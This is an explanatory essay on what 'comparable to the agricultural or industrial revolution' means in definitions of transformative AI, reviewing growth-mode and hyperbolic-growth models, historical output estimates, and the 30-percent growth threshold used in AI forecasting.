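# What the agricultural and industrial revolutions measure when AI is compared with them

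## The definition and the two revolutions it names

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He calls AI transformative if it brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He wanted the term to describe AI's impact, regardless of whether machines are conscious or can do everything a person can. A system that is far better than people at a few branches of science but poor at everything else could qualify.

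The wording leaves out what the transition has to be comparable in. It could be the growth rate of the economy, the number of people alive, how well they live, or something else again. Karnofsky granted that this leaves a great deal to judgment and added a more detailed definition, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing the technology that ends up driving such a transition.
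- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of human labour.
- It could itself be the main driver of such a transition, for example as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

The science and weapons conditions repeat the phrase "comparable to", so they also leave "comparable" undefined. The jobs condition avoids the phrase only because it describes what AI is able to do rather than its effect on the world. Karnofsky thought AI that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, though neither strictly implies the other.

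Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions of the term and found all of them somewhat ambiguous, including the two that mention the industrial revolution. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford University, credits Karnofsky with the further condition that the transition happen "over a much shorter time period", which is not in his definition.

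### The agricultural revolution

The agricultural revolution, which archaeologists also call the Neolithic revolution, was the shift from foraging (hunting, fishing and gathering wild food) to farming. It began about 12,000 years ago, after the last ice age. Matranga, in *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024), counts at least seven populations that invented agriculture without contact with one another, between roughly 12,000 and 5,000 years ago. They lived in the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa, northern China, southern China, the Andes, Mexico and North America. *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies get their food, counts at least eleven regions where people independently domesticated plants or animals, with several more under discussion. The oldest domestic cereals are 12,000 to 11,000 years old, but people may have been cultivating wild cereals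 well before that.

Much more than diet changed as people took up farming. *Unravelling domestication* (Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues, 2025) connects farming with permanent villages, dense populations, specialised crafts and political hierarchy. Food surpluses that someone could accumulate and control may also have increased inequality. The paper warns against drawing a hard line between foragers and farmers, because many societies tended wild species that were never domesticated, or farmed a little and foraged for the rest of their food. In northern China, millets were adapting to human-made landscapes by 6,500 years ago. Chemical traces in human bones link a grain-heavy diet to denser villages across East Asia by 5,000 years ago.

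### The industrial revolution

The industrial revolution was the shift to machine production and fossil energy. Historians usually place it in Britain from about 1760 to 1830, after which it spread elsewhere. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use a slightly longer span, from the mid-18th to the mid-19th century. In the chronology they adopt, large-scale use of coal replaced water power between 1770 and 1800, and steam reached textiles and railways between 1825 and 1850.

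Caprettini (2025) explains in *Nobel Prize in Economics* that earlier bursts of economic growth never lasted more than a few generations before war, epidemics or natural disasters wiped out the gains. Around 1800, growth began to last, first in Britain. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize for work on this change, has called the industrial revolution a "phase transition", after which the economy behaved differently.

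"Industrial Revolution" can therefore mean some seventy years of British history, or those years together with the sustained growth that followed across much of the world. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the broader sense. Most comparisons with AI seem to need it, because few people would consider the cotton mills of 1830 alone comparable to the invention of farming.

### Level, rate and kind

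A change can be big because a quantity ends up much higher or lower than before (a change of level), or because it starts growing faster and keeps doing so (a change of rate). A change can also be big because people come to live in a different kind of society, whatever happens to any one quantity.

A jump in output, a lasting rise in its growth rate, and a change in how people live and are governed can each happen without the others. Three imaginary countries each produce 100 units of goods a year and have long grown by 1 percent a year. The first strikes oil, and its output doubles at once, then returns to 1 percent growth. The second builds research laboratories, and its growth rises permanently to 2 percent. In the third, peasants ruled by a king move to cities and set up a republic, while output keeps growing by 1 percent.

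| Country | What changes | Output at the start | After 20 years | After 70 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | Level | 200 | 244 | 401 | 1,463 |
| Laboratories | Rate | 100 | 149 | 400 | 5,248 |
| Republic | Kind | 100 | 122 | 201 | 732 |

After twenty years, the oil country looks like the one that had the revolution. The laboratory country catches up by year seventy, and after two centuries it produces more than three and a half times as much as the oil country. The republic never appears in these figures, but a visitor from its past would probably find it the strangest of the three.

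Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. The doubling time is the number of years a quantity takes to double at a constant growth rate. It is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the annual rate as a fraction, so a quantity doubles in about 70 years at 1 percent a year and in about 35 at 2 percent. The measure is most useful for very slow growth. A rise from 0.05 to 0.1 percent a year cuts the doubling time from about 1,400 years to 700, even though the rise itself sounds negligible.

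Steam engines, electricity, modern medicine and computers radically changed the world, but The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that trend growth in output per person in the leading economy has never exceeded 3 percent a year. A technology could therefore count as transformative if "comparable" refers to the kind of change, but not if it requires a jump in growth.

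Karnofsky's own writing supports both readings. In the 2016 essay he chooses the two revolutions because they brought "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization", which is about kind. Later in the essay he makes a claim about rate, that each revolution sped up innovation and growth and so arguably made further transitions of this size more likely. His *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) returns to kind. It describes transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future", and its examples of earlier transformative events are the two revolutions and the emergence of humans.

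Economists tend to focus on the rate of growth. Trammell and Korinek start from the possibility of a transformation "as profound as the Industrial Revolution" and work out what automation would do to growth and to labour's share of income. The wiki of the online forum LessWrong explains the term through AI's effects on humanity's well-being. This is closest to a change of level, but well-being is much harder to measure than output. The 2016 wording is consistent with all of these readings.

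### Totals, averages and the Malthusian economy

Even a single quantity such as output can be measured as a total or per person. Total output is output per person multiplied by population, so when growth rates are small, total output grows at roughly the sum of the other two rates. If population and output per person each grow by 1 percent a year, total output grows by about 2 percent a year. At those rates, total output doubles in about 35 years and output per person doubles in about 70.

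Before the industrial revolution, total output could grow a great deal while output per person hardly moved. The standard explanation goes back to Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman who published it in 1798. For example, a valley might feed 1,000 people on one tonne of grain each. A better crop doubles the harvest, and for a while everyone has two tonnes. More children survive and the population rises, but the amount of land stays the same. The population stops growing when it reaches 2,000 and each person is back to one tonne. An economy is called Malthusian when extra people absorb the extra output in this way and income per head stays near subsistence.

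Matranga builds a model of the first farmers on this logic. If every source of food in the model becomes richer by the same factor, the population rises and each person eats as much as before. The model also explains why people might have settled down even though it meant eating less. A band can move between a hill and a valley with the seasons, or stay on the hill and store food. Suppose, for illustration, that the hill yields 1.6 units of food in July and 0.4 in December, while the valley yields 0.5 in December. A band that moves eats 1.6 and then 0.5, an average of 1.05. A band that stays and stores food eats 1 in both months. The band is better off staying, even with slightly less food overall, because it avoids the hungry season, when extra food matters most.

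A Malthusian process then follows, in which a steady diet raises fertility and the population grows until consumption per head is as low as a stable population allows. The skeletons of the first farmers are shorter than those of foragers and show more joint disease, which is at least consistent with this account.

The agricultural revolution could have greatly increased total output while leaving output per person unchanged or even lower. The industrial revolution eventually raised both population and living standards. Anyone who says that AI will match "the revolutions" in output has to say whether they mean total output or output per person, because the answer may be different for each revolution.

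### How large a change the definition asks for

Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it unless they already know the organisation's work. Many think it describes a much smaller change. He finds this understandable because the common phrase "fourth industrial revolution" sounds like the same idea but typically refers to one of these smaller changes. People who use the phrase usually count steam and coal as the first industrial revolution, electricity and the internal combustion engine as the second, and computers as the third.

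Luke Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history to show the scale he had in mind. On his charts, the change that followed the original industrial revolution is much larger than any that came with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions.

Some writers still use the smaller sense. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, written for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, considers whether AI is a general-purpose technology like steam, electricity and information technology, one that has many uses and raises productivity throughout the economy. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likewise explains the parallel with the industrial revolution by calling AI a general-purpose technology, and mentions electrification alongside mechanisation. AI could be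 a general-purpose technology and still fall well short of Karnofsky's standard.

To deal with the confusion, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call AI with an impact like electricity's "transformative" and reserve "radically transformative" for AI with an impact like that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Their "radically transformative" therefore matches Karnofsky's "transformative", which can confuse newcomers. The two levels differ more in how extreme the change is than in how many parts of life it affects. Electricity affected almost all of them, but it did not by itself change the trend in long-run measures of human progress the way the industrial revolution did.

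Muehlhauser's charts show the intended size of only the industrial revolution. He leaves out the agricultural revolution, explaining in a footnote that it mostly happened before recorded history. That is a good reason to omit it from charts of recorded history, but the definition still includes it. Nobody kept accounts or took a census when farming began, so estimates of the agricultural revolution's size have to come from bones, seeds and the remains of settlements.

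The omission matters because Karnofsky's definition uses the word "or". AI qualifies if the transition it brings is comparable to either revolution, so on any measure where the two differ in size, the transition only has to be comparable to the smaller one. Muehlhauser illustrates the definition with "a transition at least as large in magnitude as the industrial revolution", which is a stricter test than Karnofsky's on any measure where the agricultural revolution was smaller.

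How high the bar stands depends on the measure. The main candidates are:

- the growth rate of gross world product, which is the value of everything the world produces in a year;
- population;
- energy capture, meaning all the energy people take from their surroundings as food, fuel and raw materials, counted per person per day;
- well-being, or how good people's lives were;
- way of life, meaning how people get their living, where they settle, and how they organise households and power.

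## The growth-rate jump in the historical record

Gross world product grows far faster today than it did among foragers, but people disagree about how the growth rate rose. Some think the rate jumped twice, once with farming and once with industry, and held roughly steady in between. Others think it has been rising all along, and that the revolutions are only names for parts of one long acceleration. Both sides use nearly the same numbers, most of which are informed guesses for dates before 1800.

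### Hanson's growth modes

The best-known account of the two jumps is the economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised May 2000). He describes the past two million years as a series of "growth modes", long periods in which the world economy grows at a roughly constant rate.

Hanson took most of his data from the economic historian Brad DeLong's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998). He distrusted the oldest population figures behind that series, which he called "forty year old speculations", and replaced them with two newer estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points. He measured output by the number of people it could support at subsistence.

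He first tried adding several exponential curves, each representing one way of making a living and growing at its own constant rate. For example, an old sector might produce 1,000 units and double every 1,000 years, while a new one produces 1 unit and doubles every 100 years. Nobody measuring total output would notice the new sector for centuries. After 1,000 years it produces 1,024 units against the old sector's 2,000. After 1,200 years it produces 4,096 against 2,297, and the whole economy is growing at close to the new sector's pace.

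Hanson fitted the data with a sum of four exponential curves, with an average error of 1.8 percent. Output doubled every 230,000 years under hunting, every 860 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The fourth curve, between farming and industry, had a doubling time of 58 years, and Hanson could not connect it with anything in history. It seemed to appear only because simply adding the curves makes the change from one to the next too quick.

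So he replaced addition with a more flexible formula, which economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. If the old mode alone would produce x and the new mode alone would produce y, then

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. When a is large, output stays close to the larger of x and y, so the economy switches abruptly. When a is close to zero, the two modes blend for a very long time. This is because the growth rate of total output is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. If the new mode is four times as large as the old one, it has 80 percent of the weight when a is 1, 97 percent when a is 2.4, and only 53 percent when a is 0.094.

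The new formula needed only three modes and fitted slightly better than the four-curve sum, with the same number of adjustable parameters. The table converts the formula's doubling times into annual growth rates. The speed-up is the ratio of one doubling time to the next.

| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Largest mode from | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BC | |
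| Farming | 909 years | 0.076% | 4856 BC | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 12% | AD 2020 | 144-fold |

The estimated size of the jump to farming depends heavily on guesses about people who lived more than 10,000 years ago. In *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a message to an internet mailing list, Hal Finney (2000) quoted the tables from a draft in which Hanson still used older prehistoric figures. In that draft, hunting doubled output every 130,000 years, so the jump to farming was 143-fold. Changing a few of those guesses made the jump 70 percent bigger, while the numbers for farming and industry hardly changed. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says only that each mode grew "a hundred times faster than its predecessor", which is probably as precise as the data allow.

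The figure for industry has a different weakness, which is that the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. Hanson's 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* put the doubling time over the last century at about 15 years, a growth rate about 60 times that of the farming era. The 6.3-year figure is the pace his formula implies once the change to industry is complete.

### A sharp replacement and a slow blend

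The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson thinks this difference makes sense because hunting and farming competed for the same land and labour, so farming mostly replaced hunting, while industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology often improved farming.

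In calendar time, though, the "sharp" farming transition took much longer than the industrial one. With these parameters, farming's weight in the growth rate rises from 10 to 90 percent over about 2,400 years, and industry's over about 430 years. The farming transition is sharp only relative to the doubling time of a farming economy. It lasts less than three of those doublings, while the industrial transition lasts 68 doublings at industry's full speed.

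The slow blend also explains the late date in the table. By Hanson's formula, industry did not become the larger mode until 2020, two and a half centuries after the first cotton mills. Finney at first thought the date was a misprint and asked whether the world's farms could still be producing more than its industry. Hanson (2000) replied that he would look into it. He also pointed out that the economy grows at only half its final rate halfway through a transition, so the formula implied a 15-year doubling time in the late twentieth century.

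In the revised paper, Hanson accepts that the labels cannot be taken literally, because much of today's non-farm economy would have to belong to the "old" mode. He suggests the new mode might be science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. He considers this only weak evidence.

Hanson also tested the approach by fitting it to data up to 1900 and predicting the next century. The four-curve sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and in DeLong's series it grew 37-fold. The CES formula, which Hanson prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth because it dated industry's takeover as late as about 2060. Its estimate of industry's final doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years. He concluded that the method is better at estimating growth rates than dates. He also extrapolated to a future mode that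 doubles output within weeks, but two jumps are weak evidence for the pattern this relies on.

### One accelerating curve

The rival view is older than Hanson's. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traces it to a 1960 article by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who fitted a single curve to two thousand years of world population. Their equation is

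growth rate = s × y^B

where y is the size of the population and s is a constant. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises as the population does. This requires people to affect one another. Two isolated villages that each grow by 1 percent a year also grow by 1 percent a year when someone counts them together. If the villagers copy each other's inventions, the larger group can grow faster than either village could alone.

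Growth of this kind is called hyperbolic. If B is 1 and the population takes 1,000 years to double, its growth rate also doubles in that time, so the next doubling takes 500 years, the one after that 250, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that date to be Friday, 13 November 2026.

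They apparently chose the day as a joke, as Roodman notes in a plain-language account of his work for Open Philanthropy. Population stopped following their curve decades before that day. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Michael Kremer gave the curve an economic explanation in 1993, starting from the Malthusian economy. Suppose that, with land fixed, output equals the level of technology, A, times the square root of the population, P. Output per person is then A divided by the square root of P. Population growth keeps output per person at subsistence, so P has to rise in proportion to A squared, and a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 2 percent more people. Kremer then assumed that every person is equally likely to have a useful idea, which makes technology improve at a rate proportional to P. Population therefore grows at a rate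 proportional to its own size, and B equals 1. When he fitted the equation to a million years of population estimates, he got a B of 1.03 or 1.22, depending on the version.

Roodman applied the idea to output and added random shocks. These hit the economy at every moment, and their effects last because a shock that shrinks the economy, such as a plague, also slows its later growth. In his preferred version, which uses data from 10,000 BC to 2019, B is estimated at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before. Most of the data points lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, which is a close fit for a model with four parameters.

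In Roodman's model, output eventually becomes infinite. Starting from the economy of 2019, the median date for this is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Roodman does not expect infinite output, but he thinks the result shows that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could either surge, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. When he simulated an economy that uses up natural resources as it grows, output shot up and then fell to zero.

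Chance matters a great deal in this model. Roodman simulated history 10,000 times from 10,000 BC, and the median run exploded in 1527. In a smaller set of twenty runs, one exploded by 3000 BC and others had not by AD 5000. If the model is right, the date of the industrial revolution was largely luck, even if some kind of takeoff was almost certain.

### Why the revolutions shrink on Roodman's chart

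On Roodman's chart, history is nearly a straight line and the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations". This is partly because of the fit and partly because of the axes. Both output and time are on logarithmic scales, with time counted backwards from 2050. A log scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so the 270 years from 1750 to 2020 (300 to 30 years before 2050) take up more of the chart than the 9,000 years from 10,000 BC to 1000 BC. Stretching a period this much makes any acceleration within it look gentler.

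Hanson used the same kind of axis. When Finney asked why the next growth mode shot straight up on the chart while earlier ones levelled off, Hanson said it depended on the year he counted back from.

Roodman's prediction tests are better evidence than the chart, and they count against a perfectly smooth curve. He fitted his model to the data up to 1700 and used it to predict output in 1820. Actual output was at the 95th percentile of the model's simulations. It was again above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913, even though each new prediction used all the earlier data. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. If the curve were right and the shocks were random, the errors would not cluster in the same direction like this.

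Others had already noticed the recent slowdown. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics*, fitted similar curves, saw them rounding off, and concluded that the world had probably begun to enter a new regime. Researchers at AI Impacts, who study the future of AI, found in *Historical economic growth trends* that growth rose with the size of the economy for most of history but fell far behind that trend during the twentieth century.

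Hanson's own evidence against the smooth curve was that the best hyperbola he could fit had an average error of 10 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for his four exponentials, and reached infinity in 2004. But the four exponentials ought to fit better, because they have eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has at most three.

### Garfinkel's case against hyperbolic growth

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) asked whether growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. It is widely agreed that growth sped up in the centuries around 1800. If Kremer is right, the growth rate should also have risen in proportion to the size of the economy for thousands of years before that. Garfinkel found almost no evidence that it did.

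Much of Garfinkel's case is about the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted von Foerster's equation to the population figures up to 1700, he got a value of B between -0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, which would mean steady exponential growth. He put little weight on this result because he did not trust the figures. He considered some archaeological evidence better, mostly from radiocarbon dates, and it did not fit well with a steady acceleration.

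Garfinkel also doubted Kremer's explanation. More people having more ideas may drive growth today, but farming societies grew largely by clearing land, spreading crops and animals to new places, and slowly building up capital such as draft animals. Nomadic foragers could accumulate hardly any capital. Industrial societies have fossil fuels, fast transport and organised research. To him these look like different kinds of economy, each with its own maximum growth rate. Growth within each could have been irregular, following neither Hanson's steady rates nor Roodman's smooth rise.

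In the discussion under the essay, one reader pointed out that people believe in two jumps mainly because historians speak of two revolutions, and that this belief rests on the same shaky evidence Garfinkel was criticising. Another objection was that Hanson's model needs many more parameters than a single curve. A third was that if energy, transport, education and institutions all affect growth, someone has to explain why they would all change at once, since changes at different times would add up to a gradual acceleration. Garfinkel replied that they did change within the same few centuries, whatever the reason. He cited the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that trade raised English wages, that high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth building, and that growth then reinforced itself.

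The same reader showed with a calculation that the evidence for an early acceleration depends heavily on the estimate of output in the year 1. Suppose world output grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At that pace, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years. In DeLong's series it grew only about 50-fold, so growth must have sped up well before the industrial revolution. But if the economy of the year 1 was larger than DeLong thinks, and output only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth over the earlier period, and the evidence for an early acceleration almost disappears. The reader accepted that errors of this size were plausible and provisionally conceded the point to Garfinkel.

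Roodman's main reply was that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Kremer's value of 1 for B may well be wrong, but any B above zero produces accelerating growth and a date at which the curve reaches infinity. Roodman also complained that few people in the debate state how large and how random the errors around their curve should be. Without that, any curve fits, because the error term can absorb whatever the curve doesn't explain. Garfinkel accepted both criticisms. He added that he was testing an explanation of the industrial revolution, so only the earlier figures mattered to him, whereas Roodman was extrapolating and had good reason to use all of them.

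Roodman conceded that "growth accelerations may be best seen as episodic". His tests suggested this, and he was impressed by evidence that farming brought separate surges in different regions. He did not think this implied a calmer future, since a series of ever faster growth modes also ends in an explosion.

He still objected on theoretical grounds that Hanson's model requires every mode to exist from the beginning, growing unseen until it is large enough to measure. This is hard to take literally. In the four-curve version, industry becomes the largest mode in 1903 and doubles every 15 years. Projected back at that rate, the world's entire industrial economy in the early fifteenth century would have fed about one person. The model also describes when growth changed but not why.

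### How DeLong estimated output without records

DeLong estimated early world output by multiplying population by average income. He took the population figures from Kremer and the income figures after 1820 from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Maddison expressed incomes in 1990 "international dollars", which adjust for price differences between countries.

Following Malthus, DeLong estimated earlier incomes from population growth. In Maddison's figures from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, population grew faster when average income was higher, and each extra percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. DeLong assumed that the same relationship had always held. He therefore estimated an income of about $340 a year for a population that hardly grew, and about $117 more for one that grew by 0.1 percent a year.

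When Equitable Growth, a research organisation, reprinted the estimates in 2014, DeLong added a cheerful admission that, "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air". He argued that a population with plenty of food can grow by about 2.5 percent a year, as European settlers in the Americas did. But the world's population grew by only 0.07 percent a year between 5000 BC and 1345, so most people must have been close to subsistence. DeLong's 2026 course notes, *WEEK 2*, still start from the premise that better technology before 1500 led to more people rather than better lives.

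DeLong then adjusted for the invention of new goods. Maddison's method values past production at recent prices and does not account for people in 1800 being unable to buy a telephone or an antibiotic at any price. DeLong estimated that about three quarters of today's spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth of income since then by four. He called this choice "somewhat arbitrary" and also published a version without the adjustment.

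Maddison's early figures rely a good deal on assumptions too. According to DeLong, Maddison preferred to assume that from 1500 to 1820 average income stayed constant in Asia and Africa, grew by 0.1 percent a year in Latin America and eastern Europe, and grew by 0.2 percent a year in western Europe.

Roodman rejected both of DeLong's adjustments. He saw little reason to apply a relationship from the years when the world was escaping the Malthusian economy to the years when it was stuck in one. The method's estimates also matched Maddison's later figures poorly. Those figures show average income falling slightly between the years 1 and 1000 and then rising a lot by 1500, while DeLong's show a large rise followed by a small one. On the adjustment for new goods, Roodman pointed out that products had also become better and more varied between 800 and 1800.

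Roodman's own series uses Maddison's incomes for the years 1 and 1000 and from 1500 onwards, and $400 a year for 10,000 BC. For the gaps before 1500, he assumed that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows average income falling after the Black Death, although historians think survivors in Europe were better off. He mentions this problem.

### What this does to the fits

Estimates of world output before 1800 mostly track population. In DeLong's estimates without the adjustment for new goods, output grew 158-fold between 10,000 BC and 1500, while population grew 106-fold. Higher income per person accounts for the remaining factor of 1.5, and DeLong inferred even that from population growth. Hanson's finding that output grew a hundred or more times faster under farming therefore mostly reflects faster population growth.

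The population figures are also weak. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, a 2023 review for the book *What We Owe the Future*, found that all six main datasets rest on "educated guess-work". The datasets agree closely, but Roodman explains that this is partly because later authors copied or adjusted earlier figures. DeLong himself warned that agreement did not make the figures correct.

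DeLong's figures also seem to conflict with what he says about farmers. In the 2014 reprint he notes that men in farming societies before industry averaged 63 inches in height, against 69 inches before agriculture, and takes this as a sign of dire poverty. Yet his series has average income rising from $344 in 10,000 BC to $471 in 1000 BC. If foragers were better off than farmers, the series understates their output and exaggerates the growth that followed. This probably doesn't invalidate the series, because doubling the foragers' income would remove only one of the roughly seven doublings in output between 10,000 BC and 1500.

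The new-goods adjustment matters more for industry. Output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century with the adjustment and 19-fold without it. The adjustment also shortens the doubling time for 1950 to 2000 from nearly 18 years to 15. Hanson used the adjusted figures, so the success of his four-curve prediction depends on a number that DeLong chose somewhat arbitrarily. Finney was alarmed to learn that the figures included this adjustment.

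Hanson's preferred formula has overpredicted recent growth. Its parameters imply that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but in Roodman's figures it doubled. Adding DeLong's allowance for new goods at the same yearly rate would raise that only to about 2.3-fold.

The smooth curve depends less on DeLong's choices. The AI Impacts researchers used his figures without the new-goods adjustment and got results equivalent to a B of 0.5 to 0.75. Roodman fitted his model to both his own series and DeLong's, stopping in 2000, and B fell only from 0.60 to 0.52. The median explosion year moved from 2031 to 2022, so the exact date means little. When he raised or lowered all the ancient figures by up to a factor of 2.7, B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. But this test moves the old figures together, so it hardly addresses Garfinkel's worry about errors in one date's figure relative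 to another's, such as an estimate for year 1 that is too low relative to the one for 1500.

### What a jump can mean on a smooth curve

If growth changed in jumps, each revolution has a definite size, which is the new growth rate divided by the old one. If growth followed a smooth curve, the size depends on the start and end dates chosen. With Roodman's B of 0.55, output has to grow about 4,300-fold before the growth rate rises a hundredfold. Starting from 10,000 BC, the world economy reached that size in about the 1950s. The hundredfold acceleration is real, but it spans the whole of farming and most of industrialization. Between 5000 BC and 1700, growth would have sped up only about 18-fold.

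A jump could also mean a departure from the curve, with the economy growing faster than its size would predict. The nineteenth century qualifies, though by this standard the industrial revolution was only moderately surprising, not a hundredfold jump. We can't tell whether farming qualifies, because Roodman's preferred data begin in 10,000 BC, about when farming did, and so show no earlier trend. When he included figures back to a million years ago, his model could not easily produce such a long period of almost no growth followed by a few thousand years of rapid growth. The poor fit could indicate a break from the trend, but it could equally reflect the arrival of language or bad data.

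This second meaning is awkward to apply to AI. On Roodman's curve, growth should be exploding by about now, but actual growth has fallen behind. If AI caused an explosion in the 2040s, it would only return the economy to its old trend, yet few people would call the change untransformative for that reason.

In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that another large acceleration is plausible this century whether past growth was a smooth acceleration or a series of growth modes. He finds the case somewhat weaker if it rests on growth modes alone.

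The most useful comparison is probably between average growth rates over long periods, because it requires neither model. In DeLong's figures without the new-goods adjustment, world output doubled about every 200,000 years between a million years ago and 10,000 BC, about every 1,600 years from then until 1500, and about every 24 years in the twentieth century. Average growth was about 125 times as fast in the farming period as before it, and about 65 times as fast in the twentieth century as in the farming period. Any errors in the population figures carry over to these ratios, and different dates would change them. But only very large errors would bring either ratio below ten.

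## The growth rate AI would have to reach

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky's colleague at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report forecasting when transformative AI might arrive. She defined it as software that would change the world's trajectory at least as profoundly as the industrial revolution did, and quantified that change using economic growth. World output had grown by roughly 0.1 percent a year before 1700 and by roughly 1 percent a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. The world economy was growing by 2 to 3 percent a year when she wrote, so transformative AI would have to raise growth tenfold, to 20 or 30 percent a year.

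Cotra's version leaves out the agricultural revolution. It also counts the growth that would follow if people used the software wherever it was profitable, so AI that could cause enough growth would still qualify if governments banned it. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence*, she describes systems "capable of causing a 10 X acceleration in economic growth".

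Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson then asked whether economics gave any reason to rule out growth that fast. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), he used the top of Cotra's range as his threshold, defining "explosive growth" as growth of gross world product by more than 30 percent a year. He dropped her condition about profitable use, so his definition is met only if the growth actually happens.

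Both numbers are now several years old, but economists still use them. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, tightened Davidson's definition to exclude recoveries from a slump by requiring output in some year to exceed 130 percent of its highest earlier level. Taken literally, the definition requires only one such year. A year of 30 percent growth adds about as much output as nine years at 3 percent, but if growth then returned to normal, output would have reached a higher level without a lasting change in its growth rate.

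### What the threshold means in practice

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 10 years (start = 1) | Output after 25 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 | 11 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 | 95 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 | 706 |

(Dividing 0.69 by the growth rate gives 2.3 years for the last row. The shortcut becomes less accurate when growth is fast and compounds once a year.)

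Ten years of growth at 30 percent a year would increase output about as much as 89 years at 3 percent. Nobody in this debate specifies how long such growth has to last, but it could hardly last a lifetime, because seventy years of it would multiply output by almost a hundred million.

The world economy is forecast to grow far more slowly than this. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects growth of 3.2 percent in 2026 and 3.3 percent in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The International Monetary Fund's October forecast for 2026 was 3.1 percent, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The OECD expects the United States to grow by 2.5 percent, according to *AI投资强劲支撑 OECD上调2026全球增长预测* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN.

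US productivity is growing slowly too. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts growth in total factor productivity at about 1 percent a year over the five years to 2025. Total factor productivity growth is the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain, so better technology ought to raise it.

A tenfold increase in the growth rate, from 3.2 percent, would bring it to 32 percent a year. The OECD thinks AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. Even 0.6 points would be only about a fiftieth of that 28.8-point increase.

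### Why ten

Cotra's factor of ten depends on the dates she chose. Growth kept rising after the later nineteenth century and reached about 3 percent a year in the twentieth, about thirty times the rate before 1700. A thirtyfold increase in today's growth rate would bring it to 96 percent a year, and the economy would nearly double annually.

Davidson describes history in tenfold steps as well. The growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent and a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent, so a naive extrapolation gives 30 percent within decades. But the factor of ten here is only a convenient choice. Fivefold or twentyfold steps would describe the same acceleration equally well, and would put the next step at 15 or 60 percent.

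A tenfold jump in the growth rate is much smaller than the long-run jumps in DeLong's figures, about 125-fold for farming and 65-fold for industry. Hanson's fitted jumps are larger still. At 3.2 percent growth, the world economy doubles in about 22 years. A 65-fold jump would bring that down to four months, and a 125-fold jump to about nine weeks.

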